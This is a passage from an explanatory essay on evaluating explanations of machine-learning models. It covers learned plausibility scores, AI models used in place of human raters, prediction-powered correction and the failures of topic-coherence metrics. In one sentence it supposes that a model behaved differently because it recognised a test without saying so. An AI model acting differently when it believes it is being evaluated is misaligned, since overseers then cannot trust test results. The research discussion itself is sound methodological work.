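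They also tested three tools that describe a model's internal activity, and none improved AI predictions beyond what the conversation itself allowed. Explanations based on internal activity can also be convincing but misleading. In one case, Gemma had copied the name "xqc" from an unrelated part of its instructions. A tool's descriptions of that moment mentioned famous streamers, and because xqc is one, the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity.

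A developer can use these tests to fit a better score, based on how often people predict the model's behaviour correctly instead of how they rate the explanation. A heatmap over the husky's face would then score lower whenever it led people to mispredict the snow-based classifier. The score could still favour an explanation that leads people to correct predictions for the wrong reason, if the test inputs never expose the difference. The tests also need inputs that isolate one cause. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have behaved differently because it recognised a test without saying so, and no simple change to the prompt can settle whether that was the cause.

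### Testing people again after optimisation

With either remedy, people still need to judge the explanations once a search or a training run has finished. These explanations differ from the ones people judged before, and the score may overrate them, as the simulator of Shu and colleagues overrated the explanations trained on people's decisions.

If people dislike the RISE heatmaps made at λ = 1, the developer can learn from new ratings that the score no longer matches their opinions. But people may like the heatmaps and rate them highly, which the developer may wrongly take as success. To find out whether the heatmaps misrepresent the classifier, the developer has to ask people to predict its outputs on altered images.

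A test of people's decisions should also include enough wrong outputs. If an AI is right 95% of the time, eight randomly chosen cases have a 66% chance of containing no errors, in which case an explanation that makes people accept everything would look excellent. Palod and colleagues avoided this by making half the answers wrong. Their figures measure how well people can detect errors, but not how often people would be misled in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

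If the developer uses the new answers to improve the score, the next version needs another test with different people and cases. Otherwise the search can adapt to the test just as it adapted to the original ratings.

### When a convincing explanation is enough

Some explanations have a purpose other than describing a model. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a language model's explanations as arguments for people to weigh. For example, a model could present the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. The doctor needs to know whether the evidence applies to the patient, and can check this without knowing how the model works. Doctors' ratings of clarity and relevance would be reasonable feedback for such a system.

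Herrewijnen and colleagues also propose using language models to put technical explanations into plain words. A bank could first establish why its model refused a loan, then use applicants' ratings to choose the clearest letter. It would then have to check the letter against those reasons, because a language model can omit or invent causes when it rewrites an explanation. The letter makes a claim about the bank's model, and if that claim is false, its clarity doesn't help an applicant who spends two years following the advice. The researchers accept this limit, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

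So plausibility is a legitimate aim when readers can check the content, or when somebody has already checked it against the model. Readers also have to know whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer or only argues for that answer. The participants in the exam study thought V3's arguments showed how the AI had reached its answers, but V3 had only argued for answers that another model had produced.

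## Can AI models stand in for the human judges?

Developers have to fit a learned score to people's answers, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, as with PASTA, but a general-purpose AI model needs no such fitting. A developer can show it the two income trees, ask it to answer as a benefits officer would, and get a reply within seconds. The same model can answer questions about heatmaps, or about a kind of explanation that nobody has rated before.

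The developer still needs some human answers to check whether the model's replies resemble people's. This check matters more for a general model than for a learned score, which is fitted to the answers of particular raters. The general model learned from material collected for other purposes, so its replies may differ from the raters' in ways that nobody has corrected.

### Matching pictures without people

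Some of the closest agreement with people comes from a narrow task that involves no role-playing. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the picture-matching test that Borowski and colleagues had given to people. In this test, a participant sees images that strongly activate one unit (such as a neuron) of a vision network and images that barely activate it, then picks which of two new images activates it more. The unit's human score is the share of correct picks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) had collected these scores for 767 units in nine networks, with about 30 people per unit, at a cost of at least $12,000.

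In the automated version, a program called DreamSim takes the participant's place. It measures how alike two images look, and its makers had adjusted it to match people's judgments of similarity. The method therefore depends on human feedback, but almost none of it concerns units. For each new image, the program computes

closeness = average similarity to the strongly activating images − average similarity to the weakly activating images.

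The probability of a correct pick is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(closeness of right image − closeness of wrong image) / 0.16)).

For example, the right image might have an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.4 to the others, which gives a closeness of 0.2. If the wrong image has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5, its closeness is −0.1. The difference between the two closeness values is 0.3, so *p* ≈ 0.87. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such pairs. (The published formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing by it, but that would keep every score fairly close to 0.5, and the published scores reach 0.99.) Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only the constant 0.16 to the human scores, using 5% of the units.

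The automated and human scores correlated at 0.80 across units. With only 30 answers per unit, the noise ceiling was about 0.82, so even a better method could score only slightly higher on these data. Averaging the scores within each network raised the correlation to 0.98.

They also made predictions before collecting new answers. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest automated scores and the 42 with the lowest, and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the units with high scores, worst on those with low scores, and in between on the randomly chosen units from the earlier study. The correlation between the automated scores and people's performance was 0.85, though a high correlation is easier to get with extreme units than with typical ones.

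Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. However, the score measures whether images look alike, which is a limited kind of interpretability. Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because its units responded to colour.

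Researchers have since looked for similar measures for language models. Many study these models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, few of which are active at once. They usually evaluate a feature by writing a one-sentence description of it and testing whether a language model can use the description to predict when the feature is active. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* points out that a low score could mean that the feature is hard to interpret or that the description is poor, and adapts existing methods to score features without descriptions. The picture-matching test has the same advantage, since nobody has to describe the unit's behaviour.

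### Ratings from a model that plays a role

*XAI-ARENA* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4, a general model, to directly rate explanations from five methods, including LIME, counterfactual explanations and SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method. GPT-5.4 rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities: simplicity, clarity, adequacy for the task, trust calibration (whether it helps readers trust the model the right amount), actionability, transparency, faithfulness and overall interpretability. It played four roles when rating: a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user with no technical background.

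As a check, 48 online participants rated explanations of a single case, about whether a customer would leave a telecoms company. The researchers compared the participants' ratings with GPT-5.4's for the four text-only explanations. The rank correlation was 0.69 across 32 pairs of average ratings, one for each explanation on each of eight qualities.

This figure mixes agreement about explanations with agreement about qualities. The invented ratings below show why the difference matters.

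| | People | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of explanation A | 6 | 5 |
| Clarity of explanation B | 5 | 6 |
| Actionability of explanation A | 3 | 2 |
| Actionability of explanation B | 2 | 3 |

The rank correlation here is 0.6, yet the AI model rates the wrong explanation higher on both qualities. Its ratings match people's only in being higher for clarity than for actionability. GPT-5.4's real ratings were also higher for clarity, averaging 5.7 compared with 2.9 for actionability.

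A developer choosing an explanation needs the correlations within each quality, which ranged from −0.89 for actionability to 1.00 for simplicity and transparency. But each correlation is based on only four explanations, and if there are no ties, a random ordering of four would match people's ordering exactly one time in 24. The comparison with people is therefore too small to establish whether GPT-5.4 can pick the explanation people would prefer.

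It also can't show whether the roles are realistic, because the researchers averaged GPT-5.4's ratings over all four. As an end user, GPT-5.4 rated simplicity 1.84 points lower than it did as a developer. Real end users may well find these explanations harder than developers do, but the instructions described an end user as someone who just wants "a clear, simple explanation", and that alone could have produced the difference.

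Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the faithfulness ratings with two kinds of computed measure. The first removes features from the input, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records how much the model's output changes. Its correlation with GPT-5.4's ratings was −0.13. The second measures stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Three stability measures had correlations of 0.66 to 0.75.

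A stable explanation need not be faithful. One that always highlights the same feature would be perfectly stable, whatever the model does. GPT-5.4 also could not test the model being explained. It was told the name of the explanation method, and it rated SHAP's faithfulness 2.2 points higher than LIME's on average. SHAP's explanations were generally more stable too, which Fleischhauer and colleagues give as a partial reason for the high correlations. GPT-5.4 may have rated SHAP higher because it had learned SHAP's reputation from its training data. The low correlation with the removal test is weaker evidence against the ratings, because removal tests can also be wrong.

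The choice of AI judge also matters. The researchers repeated the text-only ratings with Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. For overall interpretability, GPT-5.4's ratings correlated at 0.67 with Claude's but only 0.18 with Mistral's, and Claude's correlated at about zero with Mistral's.

### Repeating five user studies with AI participants

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether AI models respond to explanations as people do, both in tasks and in ratings. They adapted five published user studies and ran them with 14 AI models in place of the human participants. They then ranked the explanations by the models' average results and compared this ranking with the human one. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

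| Task | What the study compares | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a rule from examples | Counterfactual explanations, causal explanations, examples alone | 0.71 |
| Judge incomes from census records | AI advice with similar cases, AI advice with a feature attribution, no advice | 0.67 |
| Say how likely you are to see a recommended film | Five explanations of the recommendation, no explanation | 0.76 |
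| Improve a diabetes classifier by changing its training data | Information about the data, about the classifier, or both | 0.57 |
| Say whether you would follow a plan to get a loan | 200 plans that differ in how much they ask the applicant to change | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65. Individual models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini.

Three of these studies had only three conditions to rank. Without ties, three conditions have six possible orders, so a random order matches the human order one time in six and has a correlation of at least 0.5 with it half the time. A single model's correlation of 0.5 in one of these studies is therefore no evidence of skill. The results across models are more impressive. In the learning study, eight of the 14 models produced exactly the human order, while random orders would have matched it two or three times. But the models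 probably learned from much of the same text, so the eight matches are not independent.

The human order may also be wrong. In the original version of the learning study, people were right 63.6% of the time with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. Kenny and colleagues' confidence intervals account for chance in the AI models' answers, but not for uncertainty in the human order.

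The loan result compares the models' ratings with a computed distance instead of human ratings. In the original study, people in Japan rated how willing they were to carry out plans that would get their loan approved. The original materials were unavailable, so Kenny and colleagues generated new plans from German credit data, for which no human ratings exist. The distance adds up the sizes of all the changes in a plan, and the positive correlation shows that the models gave lower ratings to plans that required more change. The original participants also tended to do this, but their ratings correlated only moderately with the distance. A program that just computed the distance would therefore score a perfect 1 on this test without rating plans as people do. Leaving out the loan study raises the overall average slightly, to about 0.68.

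### How a model can be wrong and still give the right order

A developer choosing between explanations needs to know which one is better for people, and may not need to know how much it helps. Kenny and colleagues derive a condition under which a model gets the order right even if its numbers are wrong. For each explanation, the model's average equals the human average plus some error. Subtracting one explanation's average from the other's gives

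model's gap = human gap + (error for A − error for B).

If people do better with A, the human gap is positive. The model's gap is also positive whenever the two errors differ by less than the human gap. The invented percentages below show how often people and two AI models answer correctly with each explanation.

| | With A | With B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| First AI model | 95% | 88% | 7 |
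| Second AI model | 75% | 77% | −2 |

The first model's scores are 25 points too high for A and 28 points too high for B. These errors differ by only 3 points, less than the 10-point gap between the human scores, so the model still ranks the two explanations correctly. The second model's scores are much closer to the human scores for both explanations, but its errors of 5 and 17 points differ by 12, which reverses the ranking. A developer who chose the AI model with the smallest errors would have picked the one that ranks the explanations incorrectly.

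The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A model that scored 90% with A and 62% with B would have errors 18 points apart and still rank the two correctly, because the difference in errors favours A, the better explanation.

The developer can't check this condition without knowing the human gap, which is what they wanted to find out. The condition does indicate when to trust a model, since a larger gap leaves more room for error. Across 26 comparisons from four of the studies, Kenny and colleagues found that more models reproduced the human order when people's results were further apart (correlation 0.54). In the learning study, neighbouring conditions were little more than two points apart, so even slightly uneven errors could change the order. Models are therefore most reliable for large differences, which even a small human study could detect.

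### Readers who already know the answer

An explanation can only improve a reader's answers if the reader would otherwise make mistakes, and AI models often make too few. Kenny and colleagues also ran the advice study on a task of naming a person's profession from a short biography. The models did so well without help that there was little left to improve, so the researchers left this version out of their main results. They changed the learning study for a similar reason. The original participants learned how drinking affects blood alcohol, but there is a well-known formula for this, so the researchers gave the AI models an invented rule about variables named x1 to x5.

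*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 people with 38 sets of answers from GPT-4o. Each question gave four measurements of an iris and asked which of two species it was. Some questions included an explanation from LIME, some included similar flowers as an explanation, and some had no explanation. People were significantly more accurate with either kind of explanation than with none, but GPT-4o's accuracy did not differ significantly among the three conditions. Every question also listed the average measurements of both species, so GPT-4o could have compared the flower with these averages and ignored the explanation.

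GPT-4o rated questions without an explanation far lower for usefulness than questions with one, although it did about equally well on both. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the explanations helped GPT-4o.

A less capable model isn't necessarily a better stand-in for a novice. Wang and colleagues also tested Mistral, a smaller model, whose accuracy did depend on the explanation. But its accuracy differed significantly between the LIME and similar-flower explanations, while people's did not. The researchers conclude that AI models can't yet replace human judges.

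Telling a model to act as a beginner does not remove what it has learned. This may be why training on Qwen's simulated decisions worked less well than training on people's decisions in the study by Shu and colleagues. Tasks with invented rules avoid this problem, but few real explanations are about such rules.

### Many replies from one model

Asking a model the same question a thousand times won't produce as much variation as asking a thousand people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which AI models' answers varied less than people's. More replies give a more precise estimate of the model's average, but that average may be far from the human one. Kenny and colleagues found that about 100 replies per condition were usually enough for a model's ranking of the explanations to stabilize. Collecting more would not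 bring that ranking closer to people's.

Low variation can also make weak effects look convincing. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Cui and others used AI models to replicate 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in direction and statistical significance. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If evaluations of explanations follow the same pattern, a model's ratings will often differ between two explanations that people find equally good.

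Models may also imitate some groups better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared how often an AI customer service agent successfully handled online requests, such as returning an order, from real customers and from customers simulated by GPT-4o. Averaged across six levels of task difficulty, the agent's success rates with real and simulated customers differed by 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, the differences were largest for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for participants in India. In a separate test, changing the model that simulated the customers changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

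These conversations did not involve explanations of a model, but a bank that uses simulated applicants to choose a refusal letter runs the same risk. The letter might suit the applicants the AI model imitates well but confuse the rest.

### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

Many researchers check a model's judgments against people's in one setting and then use the model alone in a similar one. Hullman and colleagues argue that this gives no statistical guarantee, even if the model is usually right, because its errors may differ systematically between the things being compared. A model that overrates one explanation by 3 points and underrates another by 3 has an average error of zero, but is 6 points off on the difference between them. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and others in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but estimates based on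 its labels were off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

An AI model may also agree with the human judges in a published study because its training data included the results. Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recall the published ratings from the film study, and its answers had a correlation of only 0.21 with the real ones. This makes memorisation less likely in that case, but they did not repeat the test with the other 13 models.

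A safer approach is to collect human answers for a small random sample of cases and use them to correct the simulated answers. Prediction-powered inference does this for a single average, using the same correction that Gao and colleagues used for translation systems. It takes the human average and subtracts λ times the gap between the model's average on the cases people answered and its average on the others.

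Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people can predict a classifier's output after reading its explanations. People try 200 cases and are right on 60%. An AI model is right on 80% of the same cases and on 76% of 5,000 others. The model is much better than people at the task, but the drop from 80% to 76% suggests that people happened to get slightly easier cases than usual. With λ = 1, the estimate is

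60 − (80 − 76) = 56%.

The model's advantage of 20 points cancels out because it affects both of the model's averages.

Another method, design-based supervised learning, starts from the model's average and subtracts the error found on the cases that people answered. Here this gives 76 − (80 − 60) = 56%, the same result. The researcher must know how likely each case was to be chosen for people to answer.

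Both methods guarantee that, as the samples grow, the estimate approaches the true human average and the 95% confidence intervals contain that average about 95% of the time, no matter how inaccurate the AI model is. With a well-chosen λ, prediction-powered inference is also at least as precise as using the human answers alone, because λ would be near zero if the model were useless.

The guarantee holds only if the cases that people answered come from the same population as the other cases, and the AI model was not trained on the human answers. The human sample also has to be large enough to estimate the correction reliably. If all the human answers come from students, the result describes students, even if the AI model was told to answer as a nurse. Any single study can still be off by chance.

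To compare two explanations, the researcher needs human answers for both. The correction then estimates the difference between the model's errors on the two explanations, which is the quantity in Kenny and colleagues' condition. In the earlier example of a reversed order, the researcher would find from the human answers that the second model was about 5 points too high for A and 17 too high for B. Subtracting these errors would restore the right order.

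So far, the savings have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the same precision as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of 13%. In a study of social surveys, the gain was up to 14%. If savings follow the squared correlation, as they roughly did for translation, a 13% gain implies a correlation of only about 0.34 between the model's answers and individual people's. Better models could raise the correlation, but people's inconsistency limits how far. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a human sample large enough to estimate the correction might already be large enough to use alone.

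### Choosing what to test on people

Fleischhauer et al. and Kenny et al. both recommend using AI models alongside human studies rather than in place of them. A developer with 50 candidate explanations could have a model rank them, then test the top five on people. The developer would make the final choice based on people's answers, so a ranking error could waste part of the study but couldn't by itself make a poor explanation look good.

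The ranking could still eliminate the explanation people would have found most useful, without the developer knowing. This is most likely when the candidates are similar. In one set of simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. The developer can look for such mistakes by adding a few randomly chosen rejected explanations to the human test. If people do as well with these as with the five top-ranked ones, the model's ranking was probably no better than a random choice.

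## Does a learned score stay valid for new methods and tasks?

Developers fit a score to people's answers about existing explanations, then use it on new ones. Researchers have compared automatic scores for topic models with people's answers since 2009, and these comparisons show what can go wrong. A topic model summarises a collection of documents as lists of related words, called topics. From news articles, a model might produce a clear topic, such as "farmers, farm, food, rice, agriculture", and an unclear one, such as "stories, undated, receive, scheduled, clients".

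### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Researchers used to judge topic models mainly by how well they predicted the words of new documents. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues) tested whether models that predicted well also produced topics that people understood. People saw a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Most people can pick out "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but if a topic's own words don't belong together, they have to guess. In another task, people saw the start of a document and four topics, and tried to pick the topic that the model had not assigned to the document.

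The study covered three types of model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, fitted to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight people did each task. One type, the correlated topic model, ranked the words of new documents best in five of the six comparisons, but people did worst with its topics. Models that predicted better generally did not have topics that were easier to understand, and often their topics were harder to understand. Chang and colleagues suggested that researchers could develop a computed proxy that simulates people's judgments.

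Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, tested several such proxies on the same topics. One was normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often words occur near each other in a large reference collection, such as the whole of Wikipedia. For two words, it is

NPMI = ln(P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))) / −ln P(both),

where each P is the probability of finding the word or words in a short stretch of text. If each word occurs in 1% of stretches and both occur together in 0.5%, the NPMI is ln 50 / ln 200 ≈ 0.74. Unrelated words score about 0, and words that always occur together score 1. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

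Lau and colleagues also asked people to rate each topic on a three-point scale, with about eight ratings per topic. The correlation between each model's average NPMI and its average rating was between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the articles and the reference collection. An older version of the measure, without the division by −ln P(both), reached 0.97 for the news articles but only 0.49 for Wikipedia. The Wikipedia correlation was low because the older version underrated topics made of common words, such as "city" and "county", a problem that tests on news alone would not have revealed.

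NPMI has no weights fitted to people's answers, so it is a proxy, not a learned score. But researchers adopted it because it agreed with those answers, and as with a learned score, it is an open question how well that agreement holds for new methods and tasks.

### The same measure on newer models

Developers of topic models largely stopped asking people to judge topics once they had NPMI. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that introduced neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, and none included a systematic evaluation with people.

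Hoyle and colleagues then ran such an evaluation. They compared LDA, an older model that had done well in human evaluations in 2009, with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM. For each model, they tried 164 settings and kept the version with the highest NPMI, as a developer would. At least 15 crowd workers rated each topic or looked for its intruder.

D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, and LDA came second. On Wikipedia articles, D-VAE's topics averaged 0.256 and LDA's 0.156. People did not clearly favor any one model. They found intruders more easily in D-VAE's topics but rated LDA's topics higher, and the differences were small. Average ratings were all between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3.

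To find out how often NPMI would mislead a developer, the researchers repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. When NPMI differed significantly between the sets, people's answers showed no meaningful difference in 31 to 48% of cases, depending on the task and the reference collection. For the best alternative measure, the figure was still about 19%.

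The neural models differed from the 2014 models in ways that affect NPMI. D-VAE tended to produce topics made of specialised words that rarely occur except together. Workers said they knew the words about 70% of the time for D-VAE and over 90% for the other two models. One D-VAE topic consisted of abbreviations from company earnings reports ("6mo", "otc", "qtr") and had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average rating of only 1.6. Another, about Medicare, hospitals and uninsured patients, had an NPMI of 0.13 and a rating of 2.8. The 2014 data contained fewer topics that require special knowledge because Chang and colleagues had removed proper nouns to make the task easier for people.

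Some neural models also reach higher NPMI values than any in the data Lau and colleagues used, so nobody had checked whether people's ratings keep rising at that level. Neural models also often rely on word representations that contain much of the same co-occurrence information as NPMI. Hoyle and colleagues argue that such a model could reach a high NPMI without describing the documents well, though they did not test this explanation separately.

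So researchers validated the measure on one population of topics and then used it to choose among topics from another. Developers helped create the second population by tuning their models to raise NPMI. The same can happen with any learned score that becomes a standard.

The tests with people also have limits. An accountant might find the earnings topic clear. Only 23% of workers found the intruder in a topic drawn from obituaries, even though obituaries are common in the *Times*. When Hoyle and colleagues left out workers who didn't know the words, D-VAE's results improved, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

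Language models that act as judges can have the same problem. Fleischhauer and colleagues analysed 9,988 sets of GPT-5.4 ratings of text explanations, and about 95% of these sets concerned artificial, program-generated datasets. GPT-5.4 rated explanations as more faithful on the artificial data (4.25 out of 7) than on real data (3.84). The validation study with people covered a single real case, so it can't show whether people would agree.

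### Right about methods, wrong about cases

The correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 that made NPMI popular are for whole models. For single topics, Lau and colleagues found a correlation with people's ratings of only 0.64 to 0.74, which is still respectable because one person's ratings correlated at about 0.63 with the average of the others. The two human tests, rating a topic's words and spotting an intruder word, also correlated much more strongly for models (0.90 and 0.92) than for topics (0.67 and 0.64). For example, people rated the words of one business topic as closely related but mostly missed the intruder because "loch" was among the topic's own words.

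A learned score can compare methods correctly and still be inaccurate for individual heatmaps. Suppose people rate the heatmaps that methods A and B produce for five photographs, and the score depends only on which method made each heatmap. It then gives all five heatmaps from one method the same score, even if people rated them differently.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Average |
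|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's rating of A | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| People's rating of B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Score for A | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Score for B | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The score predicts both averages perfectly, so it would be ideal for comparing the methods. But a developer who used it to choose a heatmap for each photo would always choose A, which is wrong for photos 2 and 4.

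This may have affected one use of PASTA, the score for image explanations. When Kazmierczak and colleagues used it to pick the best heatmap for each image, it selected FullGrad, the method with the highest average ratings in their data, nearly half the time. PASTA may have selected FullGrad because its heatmaps were the best for those images, or partly because they had the style of a highly rated method. The researchers could test this by comparing PASTA's choices for each image with people's.

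Averaging also reduces random error. Suppose A's explanation is better than B's by 0.3 points in every case, and the score measures this gap with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. The score is then higher for A in 62% of single cases, but its average over 100 cases is higher for A 99.9% of the time.

Averaging does not remove an error that affects all of a method's explanations. If the score also overrates each of B's explanations by 0.5 points, B, the worse method, gets the higher average over 100 cases about 98% of the time. Such errors are most likely with new methods, because the score was never fitted to people's answers about them. D-VAE's specialised topics are an example.

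On real data, the decision simulator of Shu and colleagues was better at ranking models by their average results than at choosing between two explanations of the same text. It chose the better explanation 64% of the time, and only 72% of the time when people's accuracy with the two differed by at least 25 points. When ranking four trained models, it put the best two in the right order and reversed only the last two, which were nearly tied. But it exaggerated the best model's lead, predicting 16 points when the real lead was about 9.

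### What each test can show

Researchers normally test a score on data they did not use to fit it. How much the test shows depends on what was new in those data.

The easiest test of a learned score uses new explanations from methods in its training data, judged by the same raters. A score that passes captures something general about those methods' explanations, but it may also reflect the raters' habits. Only a test with new raters can rule that out.

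Testing on new methods requires care in dividing the data. Kazmierczak and colleagues put 70% of the images and 70% of the 46 combinations of method and classifier in the training group. They trained only on explanations whose image and combination were both in that group, which are about 49% of the possible explanations. At most 9% involve neither a training image nor a training combination and can be used for validation and testing. They had to discard the rest, at least 42%, because only the image or only the combination was in the training group.

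Even so, a method from the training group could appear in the test with a different classifier. Grad-CAM, for example, appears in three combinations. If one of them is outside the training group, the chance that at least one of the others is inside it is more than 90%. To test PASTA on new methods, the researchers would have to keep all of a method's combinations in the same group.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared PASTA with an outside benchmark, which measures how far a method's heatmaps are from heatmaps made by a program that imitates human ones. The benchmark ranked RISE first, Grad-CAM second and guided backpropagation last. PASTA, whose training data did not include heatmaps from RISE or guided backpropagation, gave Grad-CAM 3.15, RISE 3.11 and guided backpropagation 1.85. They call the rankings consistent, but the top two are reversed, and a random order would also put guided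 backpropagation last one time in three.

They then used PASTA to compare classifiers of different sizes and found that several methods' explanations scored lower when the classifier was larger. After looking at sample images, they suspect that stray marks in the background are responsible. That may be right, but the comparison relies on a score instead of new ratings, as did the use of NPMI on neural topic models.

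A new task is a harder test because people may need something different from an explanation. Shu and colleagues successfully repeated their method on political speeches, but they first collected 11,615 new decisions and fitted a new simulator, so their result doesn't show whether the original simulator would have worked on the new task.

The hardest test of a learned score uses explanations optimised to score highly, since the optimisation may have exploited the score's errors. A milder test uses existing items with extreme scores. The picture-matching score of Zimmermann and colleagues passed this milder test, correctly predicting which units new participants would find easy or hard.

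The table summarises the results for four scores. A dash means no direct test.

| Score | New explanations | New raters | New methods | New tasks | Optimised explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI for topics | Correlation of 0.64 to 0.74 | Yes, with weaker agreement | Exaggerated differences | Worked on news and Wikipedia | Exaggerated differences |
| Formula score | R² of about 0.55 | Indirect | – | – | Indirect and mixed |
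| PASTA | Correlation of 0.50 at best | – | Three methods, top two reversed | – | Researchers' inspection only |
| Decision simulator | Right for 64% of pairs | Yes, from the same website | Average error of 4.5 points | – | Right winner, accuracy 7.5 points too high |

Nobody directly compared the shared formula score with formula size, but the engineering students' choices among formulas from different searches provide indirect evidence. Among the more complex formulas, their choices suggest that the score was better than size for house prices and worse for credit approval.

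The simulator has the best results in the table, but its tests overlap. The four trained models were new sources of explanations, and new participants tested them. Shu and colleagues measured the error separately for human-written and AI-written texts and averaged it over all four models, so the reported 4.5 points include the larger error for the optimised explanations.

### What a report on a score should disclose

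Other researchers can't judge a score if they can't reproduce it. NPMI depends on the reference collection, the number of words per topic and the length of the passages in which it counts words appearing together. Of the papers in Hoyle and colleagues' survey that used automatic coherence measures, only 28% explicitly stated the reference collection. Some authors used whole documents as the passages, a version of NPMI that nobody had compared with people's judgments.

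A report on a learned score should therefore include:

- the exact question that people answered, and how the researchers combined their answers
- who the raters were, how many judged each explanation and how far they agreed
- the methods, models and tasks that the explanations came from, and the range of scores among them
- whether the test data contained new explanations, raters, methods or tasks, and whether variants of one method appeared in both training and test data
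- the agreement with people on pairs of explanations of the same case, as well as across methods
- the results of any test in which new people judged explanations optimised for the score
- the code and weights, or the exact version and prompt if the score comes from a language model

The range of scores covered by the human ratings is worth reporting. If a new method scores above that range, its developer should collect new ratings before claiming an improvement. Publishing raters' individual answers alongside the averages also lets other researchers estimate the noise ceiling, divide the data more strictly and refit the score when new methods appear.
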